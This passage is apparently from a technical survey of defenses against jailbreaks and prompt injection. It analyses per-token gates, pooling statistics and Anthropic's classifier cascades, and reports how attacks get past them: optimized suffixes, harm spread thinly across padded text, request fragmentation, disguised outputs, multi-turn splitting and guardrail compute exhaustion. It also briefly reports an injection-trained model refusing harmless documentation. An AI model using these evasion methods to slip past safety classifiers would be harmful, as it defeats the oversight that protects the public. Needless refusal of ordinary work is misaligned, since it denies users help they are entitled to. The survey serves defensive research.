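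Another test used a gradient search to find a suffix for each of 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, an ordinary transformer. The search ran with the steering always on, so each suffix had to overcome it. Over three repetitions, the attack success rate against the gated system was 15.3%, compared with 3.7% for suffixes found without the steering. Against always-on steering, the suffixes found with steering on succeeded 2.3% of the time.

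The paper's main text describes this as an attack on the whole gated system, but its appendix shows that the search optimized only against the steering, not the detector. The suffixes happened to lower the detector's scores too, so the gate steered at fewer layers. In one repetition, the suffixes succeeded 16% of the time with no defense, 12% with the gate and 5% with always-on steering. If the gate had caught or missed each prompt at random, the identity would give 0.12 = 0.16m + 0.05(1 − m), so the share of prompts missed, m, would be about 64%. This is a rough estimate from 100 prompts, but it suggests that gating lost more than half the effect of always-on steering.

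The same kind of search failed on Falcon-Mamba. The detector fired on all 100 prompts, and 1.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 15.0% without a defense. This search didn't target the detector either, so the result doesn't show that detectors on state-space models are inherently robust. When Bosco and Srinivasan optimized a suffix directly against Falcon-Mamba's detector, the share of attacks it caught fell from 100% to zero, and the attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. Recalibrating the threshold or pooling the token scores differently stopped that attack.

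Detectors can also fail against attacks that use no optimization. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the detector caught 100% of harmful prompts, but it caught none when they were wrapped in a well-known role-play template.

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the detector, not the steering, is the vulnerable part of the system. The Mistral result supports them, because the same suffixes succeeded much more often when a detector decided whether to steer. But it isn't a hard test of the steering. The suffixes succeeded only 16% of the time with no defense, as scored by the judge model used for these figures, so a stronger attack might beat the steering too.

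The steering can also fail on attacks that the detector catches, so the detector is the limiting part only when the intervention works. On Mistral, steering raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%, even though the detector fired on every one. In the identity, m was zero and s₁ was very high. A fixed refusal would have stopped these attacks.

### Making a gate fire on harmless text

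A gate can also make the opposite error and fire on harmless requests. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a detector trained only on plain prompts learned to recognize jailbreak templates instead of harmful requests. On Falcon-Mamba it fired on 78% of harmless requests inside a template, and on two transformers it fired on all of them. Adding such requests to the training data cut the rate to zero on these three models, but on one component of a hybrid model the retrained detector still fired on all of them.

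Single words can have a similar effect. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five injection detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then on the same prompts with those words removed. Removing the words cut ProtectAI-v2's false-alarm rate from 53.9% to 23.8% and PromptGuard2's from 11.5% to 1.7%, so the words explain many of these two detectors' false alarms. The two worst detectors rejected more than three-quarters of the prompts with or without the words, so most of their false alarms must have another cause.

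These mistakes affect real users, because people who work on security write about attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined 872 harmless prompts from outside sources and found that 22.7% contained terms associated with overriding instructions. A simple word-based classifier assigned an 85% probability of injection to a request for help writing a hijack-resistant system prompt. Removing the gate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a model that was trained to resist injections and refused software documentation because the text explained how to "ignore" differences in spacing.

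*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares general safety classifiers on harmless prompts with one, two or three suspicious words. The false-alarm rate of one classifier, Granite, rose from 1.77% with one word to 10.62% with three, but two others, ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms.

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short strings that make a safety classifier reject whatever request they accompany. A string of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests. The string did not have to look obviously harmful, so a user might not notice it. But the attacker needs the classifier's weights to find such a string, and has to insert it into the template that the victim's software adds to each request. The attacker could do this by exploiting a flaw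 in that software, for example, or by tricking the victim into installing a bad template.

Indirect injection is an easier route, because the attacker already controls some of the text the system reads. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) studies an attacker who adds a single document to the collection that a question-answering system searches. If the system retrieves the document, its contents can make the model refuse a harmless question.

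A per-token gate should limit this kind of damage, since a false alarm removes some words rather than the whole request. But the attacker may be able to influence which words are removed. Because PISanitizer deletes whole spans, someone who put instructions on either side of a colleague's sales figure in a shared document might get the figure deleted too. The user would receive a summary with no sign that the figure was missing, which could be worse than an obvious refusal.

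An attacker can also make a gate use much more computation. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that imitates the format of a guardrail's own analysis, which makes the guardrail reason at length and use 13 to 63 times as many tokens. Some systems let a request through when the guardrail runs out of time or computing power, so an attacker can overload their guardrails to get a harmful request through unchecked.

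## Why spreading a signal defeats a per-token threshold

An attacker can raise a selector's miss rate by spreading the harm among many tokens, so that no single token stands out. A defense can often detect such an attack by adding up every token's score, but the total doesn't show which tokens to edit. We can roughly estimate the size of these effects with a simple statistical model.

### Four hundred tokens

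Suppose an email has n = 400 tokens. If it is harmless, its token scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack raises the scores by a total of A, which the attacker can divide equally among any k of the n tokens. Those k tokens then average A/k, while the others still average 0.

Suppose A is 80 and the selector marks every token that scores above 4. About one in 32,000 harmless tokens scores that high, so the selector marks at least one token in about 1.3% of harmless emails. This is a maximum test, because some token exceeds the threshold exactly when the highest score does.

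The alternative is a sum test, which adds up the scores and divides by √n to keep the scale the same for texts of any length:

z = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / √n

For harmless text, z exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. The attack raises z by A/√n = 80/20 = 4 on average, no matter how many tokens the harm is spread across.

| Tokens sharing the harm | Average score of each | Harmful tokens marked, on average | Chance that any token is marked | Chance that the sum test detects the attack |
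|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 100% | 95% |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 100% | 95% |
| 40 | 2 | 0.9 | 61% | 95% |
| 80 | 1 | 0.1 | 11% | 95% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 2.9% | 95% |

If the attacker puts all the harm in 8 tokens, the selector marks all 8, but if the attacker spreads it over all 400 tokens, the selector has a 2.9% chance of marking any of them, not much higher than for a harmless email.

The selector can also detect an attack without marking enough tokens to remove the harm. With 40 harmful tokens, there is a 61% chance that at least one scores above 4, so a gate that refused the whole email whenever that happened would stop 61% of these attacks. But the selector marks only about one of the 40, so deleting the marked tokens would leave nearly all the harm in place.

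### Padding and windows

An attacker can weaken the sum test by adding harmless text. With 3,600 extra tokens, the harm still adds 80 to the total, but the total has more random variation, so the average z falls to 80/√4,000, or about 1.3, and the detection rate falls from 95% to 14%. Padding is much less useful against the maximum test. To keep false alarms at 1%, the defender only has to raise the threshold from about 4.1 to about 4.6, and a token whose score averages 10 will still exceed it.

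Padding works even better if it scores slightly below average. At −0.02 per token, the 3,600 extra tokens would subtract 72 from the total and cancel most of the attack's 80. Bosco and Srinivasan found a similar weakness in their detector, which averages over the prompt, when they added harmless sentences. Recalibrating the detector's threshold removed the weakness.

Window pooling is a compromise between the two tests. It computes z for every run of w consecutive tokens and takes the highest value:

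max over t of (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ) / √w

Suppose the 400 harmful tokens stay together in the padded email, and the defender divides the email into ten blocks of 400, one of which happens to contain exactly those tokens. With a threshold of 3.09, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, the defender detects the attack 82% of the time. With blocks of 10 tokens, the harm raises z by only 0.2 × √10 = 0.63 in each affected block, and the detection rate is about 2%. The blocks therefore have to be about as long as the harmful passage, and the attacker chooses that length. If the attacker spreads the harm evenly over all 4,000 tokens, the defender can do no better than the sum test, which detects the attack 14% of the time.

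*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares pooling rules on real hidden states. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them, including the three below, only on short prompts, then tested them on requests placed in or next to huge amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

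| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

This pattern fits the model. Padding dilutes a short request's effect on the mean score, while the maximum score is more likely to cause a false alarm as the text gets longer. In the model, a threshold of 4 gives false alarms on 1.3% of 400-token texts but on practically every 900,000-token text. Raising the threshold to 5.6 would bring the rate for the longer texts down to about 1%.

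The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the probes also differ in other ways. Another probe that used the maximum but was trained differently flagged only 7.8% of the harmless long prompts and missed 0.4% of the long attacks. The long attacks were also short requests surrounded by a lot of code, which suits a short window best. Conversations that turned malicious over several turns are closer to a spread attack, and the window probe missed 26.3% of those.

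Short windows are common in this kind of work. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced the maximum of rolling averages for probes, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses it with a 16-token window. In the model, a window of that length turns a shift of 0.2 per token into a z of only 0.8, far too small to detect.

### Sparse and dense signals

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) uses two parameters to describe the general statistical problem of detecting a few shifted values among many ordinary ones. Of n items, n^(1−β) are shifted, so a larger β means a sparser signal. Each of these is shifted by √(2r log n), so a larger r means a stronger signal. In a text of 400 tokens, β = 1/2 corresponds to 20 affected tokens and β = 3/4 to between four and five.

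When β is below 1/2, the signal is dense, and tests that add up evidence from every item work well. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) shows that adding the squared scores is essentially optimal in this range if the shifts can go in either direction. If harm only raises scores, squaring loses information. For the attack spread over 400 tokens, the sum of squares rises by only about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 4 for the plain sum. However, an attacker can cancel the rise in a plain sum, but not in a sum of squares, by padding with low-scoring tokens.

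When β is above 3/4, the signal is very sparse and the maximum test is optimal. Between 1/2 and 3/4, neither the maximum test nor a test on the total is optimal. The affected items are too few to move the total much and too weak to stand out individually, but there may still be more fairly high scores than chance would produce. Donoho and Jin detect this excess with a statistic called higher criticism, based on an idea from the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young researcher is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, even though chance alone should produce 12.5.

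Higher criticism makes this comparison at many thresholds and takes the largest discrepancy:

HC = max over t of [N(t) − n·p(t)] / √[n·p(t)·(1 − p(t))]

Here N(t) is the number of scores above t, and p(t) is the probability that a harmless score is above t. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) simulated a million scores, of which about 1,000 had a shift of 2. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the maximum test would detect this signal about 15% of the time and the sum test about 37%. But about 32 harmless scores should exceed 4 by chance, and the signal raises the expected count to 54, so a test that counted scores above 4 would detect the signal nearly 90% of the time. Higher criticism doesn't require choosing the threshold of 4 in advance, and in the simulation its values with and without the signal were well separated.

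Some signals are too weak for any test. The boundary is

r = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and r = (1 − √(1 − β))² for larger β.

Below the detection boundary, even the best test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to nearly 1 when n is large, which is no better than guessing. These results describe the limit as n grows, and Donoho and Jin warn that near the boundary the theory may need enormous samples to apply. For a 400-token email, the results are only a rough guide to which test to use.

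There is evidence of the same issues in scores from real text. A watermark subtly biases a model's choice of tokens so that somebody with a secret key can later recognize the text, usually by adding up a score for each token. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, tested such a sum on 400-token texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. It detected 87.8% of the unedited texts. Replacing a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms lowered this to 64.7%. Replacing the 20 tokens whose scores were strongest, also 5% of the text, lowered it to 30.2%, so those tokens contributed a large part of the signal even though it was nominally spread over the whole text.

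The same could be true of a harmful prompt, so an attacker who can see the token scores might need to reword only a few of the strongest tokens to get past a sum test. Li and colleagues did better with a test that, like higher criticism, compares the whole distribution of scores with what chance would produce. According to *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025), such tests hold up well because removing a few extreme scores barely changes the overall distribution.

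### Knowing that harm is present and knowing where

Suppose the attacker divides the harm among 200 of the 400 tokens, so each averages 0.4. The sum test still detects the attack 95% of the time. To decide which tokens to delete, the defender could set a threshold of 0.2, halfway between the harmless average of 0 and the harmful average of 0.4. This would mark 58% of the harmful tokens and 42% of the harmless ones. The defense would delete half the email and leave 84 of the 200 harmful tokens, which is only slightly better than deleting tokens at random.

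The million-score example has the same problem. Of the roughly 54 scores above 4, about 32 are harmless, and about 977 of the 1,000 affected scores are below 4. The number of scores above 4 is good evidence that something is wrong, but picking out those scores is a poor way to find the affected ones.

Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, compare the signal strength needed for three goals. Detection means knowing that some items are affected. Approximate recovery means finding nearly all of them with few false alarms, and exact recovery means finding all of them with no errors. For β = 3/4, their formulas give these minimum shifts:

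| Goal | Minimum shift | With 10 harmful tokens out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | √(½ log n) | 2.1 |
| Approximate recovery | √(3/2 log n) | 3.7 |
| Exact recovery | √(9/2 log n) | 6.4 |

Averaging several independent measurements of each item would reduce the noise. Gao and Stoev calculate that approximate recovery takes three times as many measurements as detection, and exact recovery nine times as many. But a defender has only one copy of the text, and running several selectors on it would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The gap between detection and exact recovery also widens as the signal becomes denser, so spreading the harm makes the harmful tokens harder to find even when the attack as a whole remains detectable.

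Pooling may therefore detect that an email is hostile without identifying which tokens to edit. The defense could then withhold the email, steer the model's hidden states throughout, or have another model rewrite the text. All three can affect harmless text too, which selective editing was meant to avoid. A long window can at least narrow the search to a passage, so if all the harm is in one paragraph, the defense can remove that paragraph and keep the rest of the email.

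### The same problem in steganography

Steganography hides a message in an innocent file, called the cover, so that an observer doesn't suspect the message exists. The cover might be a digital photo, for example. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker considers a sender who can divide a message among many covers and an observer who combines the evidence from all of them. Ker finds that the amount the sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of covers. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* applies the same idea to the size of a single cover.

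The sum test gives a simple version of this law. Its power depends on A/√n, so a sender who wants to keep this ratio at a safe level c can hide at most

A = c√n

An attacker with four times as much cover text can hide only twice as much material. In the email attack, lowering the average z from 4 to 1 would take 6,400 tokens instead of 400, and an attack with twice the harm would need 25,600. If spreading the harm out doesn't reduce its total, a defender who pools across tokens can force the attacker to use many more tokens to stay hidden.

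Ker also finds that in many situations the sender should not spread the message over all the covers. In the model, the best strategy depends on how the observer pools the scores. Suppose the observer only counts the tokens that score above 0. Concentrating the harm in 8 tokens adds about 4 to an expected count of 200, which is well within chance variation. Spreading it over all 400 tokens adds about 32, which is more than three standard deviations. The attacker should therefore concentrate the harm against this counting rule, even though spreading it defeats the maximum test.

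The square-root law has exceptions. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes it as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect hiding methods. With a perfect method, which leaves the cover's statistics unchanged, the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the cover's size. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) also warns that the law depends on which hiding methods one considers realistic. Here, the equivalent of a perfect method is wording that the selector scores exactly like harmless text, in which case A is zero and the attacker needs no padding.

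How well a signal hides also depends on what it is hidden in. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a uniform image hides a message much less securely than a richly textured one. By analogy, an attack might be easier to hide in a document whose harmless tokens already have erratic scores, such as a security manual, than in a short note about a meeting.

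In steganography, the recipient of a hidden message often has a secret key that the observer lacks. The language model has no such key, so a defender who runs the same model on the same text can in principle find whatever the protected model can piece together.

### How real text differs from the model

In the model, token scores are independent, but scores within a document tend to rise and fall together. Every token in an email about network security might score slightly higher, whether or not the email is hostile. Suppose the average scores of harmless emails vary by topic with a standard deviation of 0.1, equivalent to a correlation of only 0.01 between any two tokens in the same email. The sum test then needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and its detection rate for the 400-token attack falls from 95% to about 30%. Longer emails wouldn't solve the problem, because a shift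 of 0.2 on every token never exceeds two standard deviations of the variation between topics, however many tokens there are.

Correlation can also help a detector when the signal is sparse. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (Hall and Jin, 2009) shows that, for such signals, independent noise is the hardest case if the detector knows the pattern of correlation and uses it. If the noise is the same at every position, for example, the detector can subtract it. Subtracting an email's average score would remove the topic's effect on the scores and make a few harmful tokens easier to see, but it would also remove the signal from harm spread evenly over the whole email.

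The assumption that harm is additive is also doubtful. In the model, A stays at 80 however the attacker divides the harm, but a request broken into innocent pieces may lose most of its score while keeping its meaning. A selector that judges each token in isolation might give ordinary scores to all three innocent statements that replaced the marmalade instruction. The sum test would then have no elevated scores to add up, and no pooling rule can fix that.

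Selectors that use hidden states have a better chance, because a late token's hidden state also reflects the text before it. The model's internal processing can in effect turn a dense signal, spread over many tokens, into a sparse one, concentrated in a few. Suppose the last token of the email has an average score of 6 and all the others average 0. The last token then exceeds a threshold of 4 about 98% of the time, while z in the sum test rises by only 0.3.

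Some experiments support this idea. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules across 20 domains, using texts of at most 512 tokens. The AUROC was 0.952 with the last token alone, 0.885 with the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 with the mean. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance topics, the last token worked best only for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for the other two. Neither comparison involved an attacker trying to spread harm across many tokens.

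This accumulation helps the defender detect an attack more than remove it. The last token may be a full stop, and deleting it would leave the harmful text untouched. Changing its hidden state could do more, but the model can still use the hidden states of earlier tokens, which contain the pieces of the request. A per-token intervention could therefore flag the right hidden state and still fail to stop the attack.

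Finally, the protected model has to reassemble the request, which limits the attacker because a request that is too fragmented or diluted may no longer work. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, study a related limit in steganography, where the observer damages the cover instead of just inspecting it. Without a secret key, the number of errors needed to destroy the message grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. A cover 100 times as long needs at most about 10 times as many errors, so a message becomes more fragile as it is spread over a longer cover.

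A defender could lightly alter the whole text without having to locate the attack, but this may not be enough to disrupt a spread attack on a language model. Language is redundant, and a model can often recover the meaning of a damaged or reworded sentence. In Pai's tests on professional documents, paraphrasing everything lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point.

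## Requests whose harm is spread across harmless-looking text

Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested the classifiers that guard its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which aims to stop the models from helping build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer at every token as the model writes it, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high. In automated tests on unfamiliar jailbreaks, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

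Spreading harm across harmless-looking text can also get past classifiers that allow or block a whole prompt or answer instead of editing individual tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past such classifiers. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into harmless-looking segments, scatters them through a longer text and relies on the model to reassemble them. It works because the prompt classifier checks the request before it has been reassembled. An output obfuscation attack gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that only someone who has seen the prompt can understand it. This works because the answer classifier checks the answer without the prompt.

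### What the attacks cost the attacker

A model that has to reassemble a question and disguise its answer may answer less accurately. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined fragmentation with disguise. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

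An attacker can choose, from all the attacks that get through, the one that leaves the model most capable, so the loss of capability under the first attack is not a reliable safeguard. A model that is barely better than guessing is little help with a difficult weapons project, but the gap between 32.3% and 49% shows that some attacks leave the model more capable than others. Cunningham and colleagues think attackers can probably find attacks that weaken the model less than either of these.

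The performance loss from jailbreaking also seems to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with maximum thinking. One likely reason is that 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and strong models can decode ciphers that weak ones can't. The loss was larger on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall, and a preliminary test on a longer practical task found a loss of 40%. Jailbreaks can therefore still reduce performance, but Zhu and colleagues recommend against relying on this loss when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

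### Checking the answer together with the prompt

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the growing answer together with the prompt. Scattered fragments often become detectable once the model starts to respond, because it has to join them up. A disguised answer is also easier to recognize next to the prompt that set up the disguise.

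To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack them. The red-teamers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that extract detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in a set. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions that were at least half as good as an unguarded model's. The table covers the exchange classifier and two later systems, with compute shown relative to the original pair of classifiers.

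| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Because the counts are small, red-teamers would have found two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts about a fifth of the time even if the exchange classifier were no better than the separate ones. They found 8 in 993,000 attempts across the three newer systems, which is better evidence of an improvement, although Anthropic changed half of the questions and the rewards along the way. The time needed to find attacks also suggests an improvement. Red-teamers found four attacks that answered all eight questions against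 the separate classifiers, taking 27 hours each on average, and only one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

### Escalating instead of refusing

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier for a decision. The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 3 units of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units instead of 3. The cascade, newer classifiers and other engineering improvements together reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

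A false alarm in the first stage costs some computation but doesn't bother the user. The designers can therefore set its threshold low, so that it misses few attacks. It still has to catch them, though, because the second stage never checks what the first stage lets through. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of attacks and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses

m = m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂

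With m₁ = 2% and m₂ = 5%, the cascade misses 6.9%.

Paid red-teamers found no attack that made this version answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty program's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists.

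### A probe as the first stage

In the final version, a linear probe on the protected model's own hidden states replaces the cheap classifier. The model has already computed these states, so the probe costs almost nothing. For each token t, it combines the hidden states from all layers into one long vector ψₜ and computes a score zₜ = w·ψₜ + b. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average this score over the last 16 tokens:

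z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The averaging keeps one stray token from triggering the probe. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it is simpler to compute.

The training data has one label for each exchange, y, which doesn't show where the harm is. Suppose an answer about the secret sauce opens with a paragraph on the company's history and then gives the recipe. The label is "harmful", but the opening paragraph could just as well begin a harmless answer. A loss that treated all tokens equally would push the probe to raise the score of company history. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how harmful the probe already finds it:

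L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

Here σ converts a score to a probability, and BCE is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. If three positions have scores of −3, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.2%, 5% and 95%. The probe therefore learns mostly from the highest-scoring text, which is the strongest evidence of harm in a harmful exchange and the worst false alarm in a harmless one.

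A window this short misses thinly spread harm, but it probably works here because an attacker can scatter the question more easily than the answer. A detailed recipe usually takes several consecutive sentences, and by the time the model writes them, its hidden states also reflect the reassembled question. To evade the window, the attacker would also have to dilute or disguise the answer, which would likely make it less useful.

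Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming. It did almost as well as the better classifier from the cascade, and it got worse when they left out the averaging or the weighting. The two also made somewhat different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system decides on the basis of

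z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in roughly 1,700 hours of attacks. However, Zhu and colleagues have since reported an automated attack that evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers almost every time, with very little loss of capability.

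When this system detects an attack, it stops the answer instead of trying to remove the harmful part of the prompt and answer the rest. If a request is split into scattered pieces, it is hard to say which part of the prompt would be left to answer.

### Defenses that need something to remove

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested defenses that rely on the harm being in a removable part of the prompt. They define a semantic jailbreak as a fluent prompt that can't be neutralized by removing any compact set of tokens. The harm is in the meaning of the whole prompt. Role-play and hypothetical scenarios are common examples, and experts used a similar principle when they recast commands as statements to get past CommandSans.

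Pratap and colleagues collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption that each of six published defenses depends on and predicted how each would fail. They did not adapt the attacks to the defenses. The table gives attack success rates for five of the defenses but not for the sixth, which monitors conversations.

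| Defense | What it does | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes 10% of characters in ten copies, then takes a majority vote on the answers | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes more and more of the end and runs a safety filter on each version | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of tokens in seven copies, has the model fill them in, then votes | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
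| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt seven times, then votes | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks prompts made of improbable tokens | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check have mathematical guarantees, but only against attacks that add a fragile or removable suffix to a harmful request. The clearest sign that the guarantees didn't apply here is that the attack success rate against Erase-and-Check was 13.16% whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Deleting more text never exposed a request that the filter could recognize. The two defenses that reword or refill the prompt try to preserve its meaning, which is the harmful part in these attacks. A model that fills in the gaps in a role-play prompt is likely to recreate it.

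Almost all of this evidence comes from two models, since the other four refused all 100 prompts without any defense. Pratap and colleagues also conclude that a defense can make a model less safe, mainly because SmoothLLM raised the success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. That conclusion is less certain, because this is the largest increase among 30 comparisons and they didn't correct for making so many. A filter that can only block prompts also shouldn't make a model comply more often, yet attacks on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, and attacks on Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. Some of the differences in the table must therefore come from chance or from how the runs were set up. The more modest conclusion that none of the five defenses protects consistently against these prompts is reasonably well supported.

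### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter scores a text of n tokens by how poorly a language model predicts it:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Researchers proposed filtering on perplexity because the gibberish suffixes that automated searches produce are extremely improbable. Pratap and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90% of one kind of these suffixes have a perplexity above 1,000.

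Even gibberish can be hard to detect if the filter averages over the whole prompt. For example, if 80 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, are followed by 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 44. A short window solves that problem, but it doesn't help with a semantic jailbreak, where every token is ordinary. In the audit, the perplexity test used a ten-token window and five thresholds, and it never fired in 3,000 checks. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of those checks. A second rule, based on token ratios, filtered out another 803, which may be why fewer attacks succeeded on Phi-4.

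Earlier work had already found limits to this method. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) notes that perplexity alone can produce many false alarms. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that a perplexity filter perfectly separated gibberish suffixes from natural prompts, until an adaptive search produced suffixes with lower perplexity than natural prompts. So attackers who use a suffix can also evade the filter.

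Dispersal has also worked against guardrails that inspect long text in limited windows, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt Overflow*.

### Splitting a request over several turns

An attacker can also divide a request among several messages that each look harmless. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites tests in which people using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that kept the success rate of single-turn attacks below 10%.

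The sixth defense in the audit by Pratap and colleagues monitors conversations for this kind of attack. After each turn i, it computes ℓᵢ, which is positive if the turn's score is more typical of harmful conversations than of harmless ones. It then updates a running total,

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

and stops the conversation when G reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, a conversation in which each turn adds 1 stops at the third turn. But if four polite turns contribute −0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the total goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and never comes near the threshold.

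Of 6,000 four-turn conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of those, compared with 15.1% of the conversations where the jailbreak failed. DeepSeek-R1 had refused every single-turn prompt when it had no defense, but 75.7% of the four-turn attacks on it succeeded.

The result counts heavily against adding up scores turn by turn, but not against monitoring in general. Pratap and colleagues chose this stopping rule, which the monitor's original designers didn't specify, because it is provably optimal when harmful turns score higher on average. Half of the conversations also used a keyword scorer, which is a poor way to catch an attack made of innocent wording. The original monitor stopped 93% of attacks on its designers' own benchmark.

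Other ways of combining the scores may work better than a weighted average. An average doesn't reflect persistence, because ten turns that each score 0.4 have the same average as one. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) reports 90.8% recall at a 1.2% false-alarm rate with a formula that adds persistence to the highest score. But if no turn scores above normal, the monitor has to assess the turns' combined meaning.

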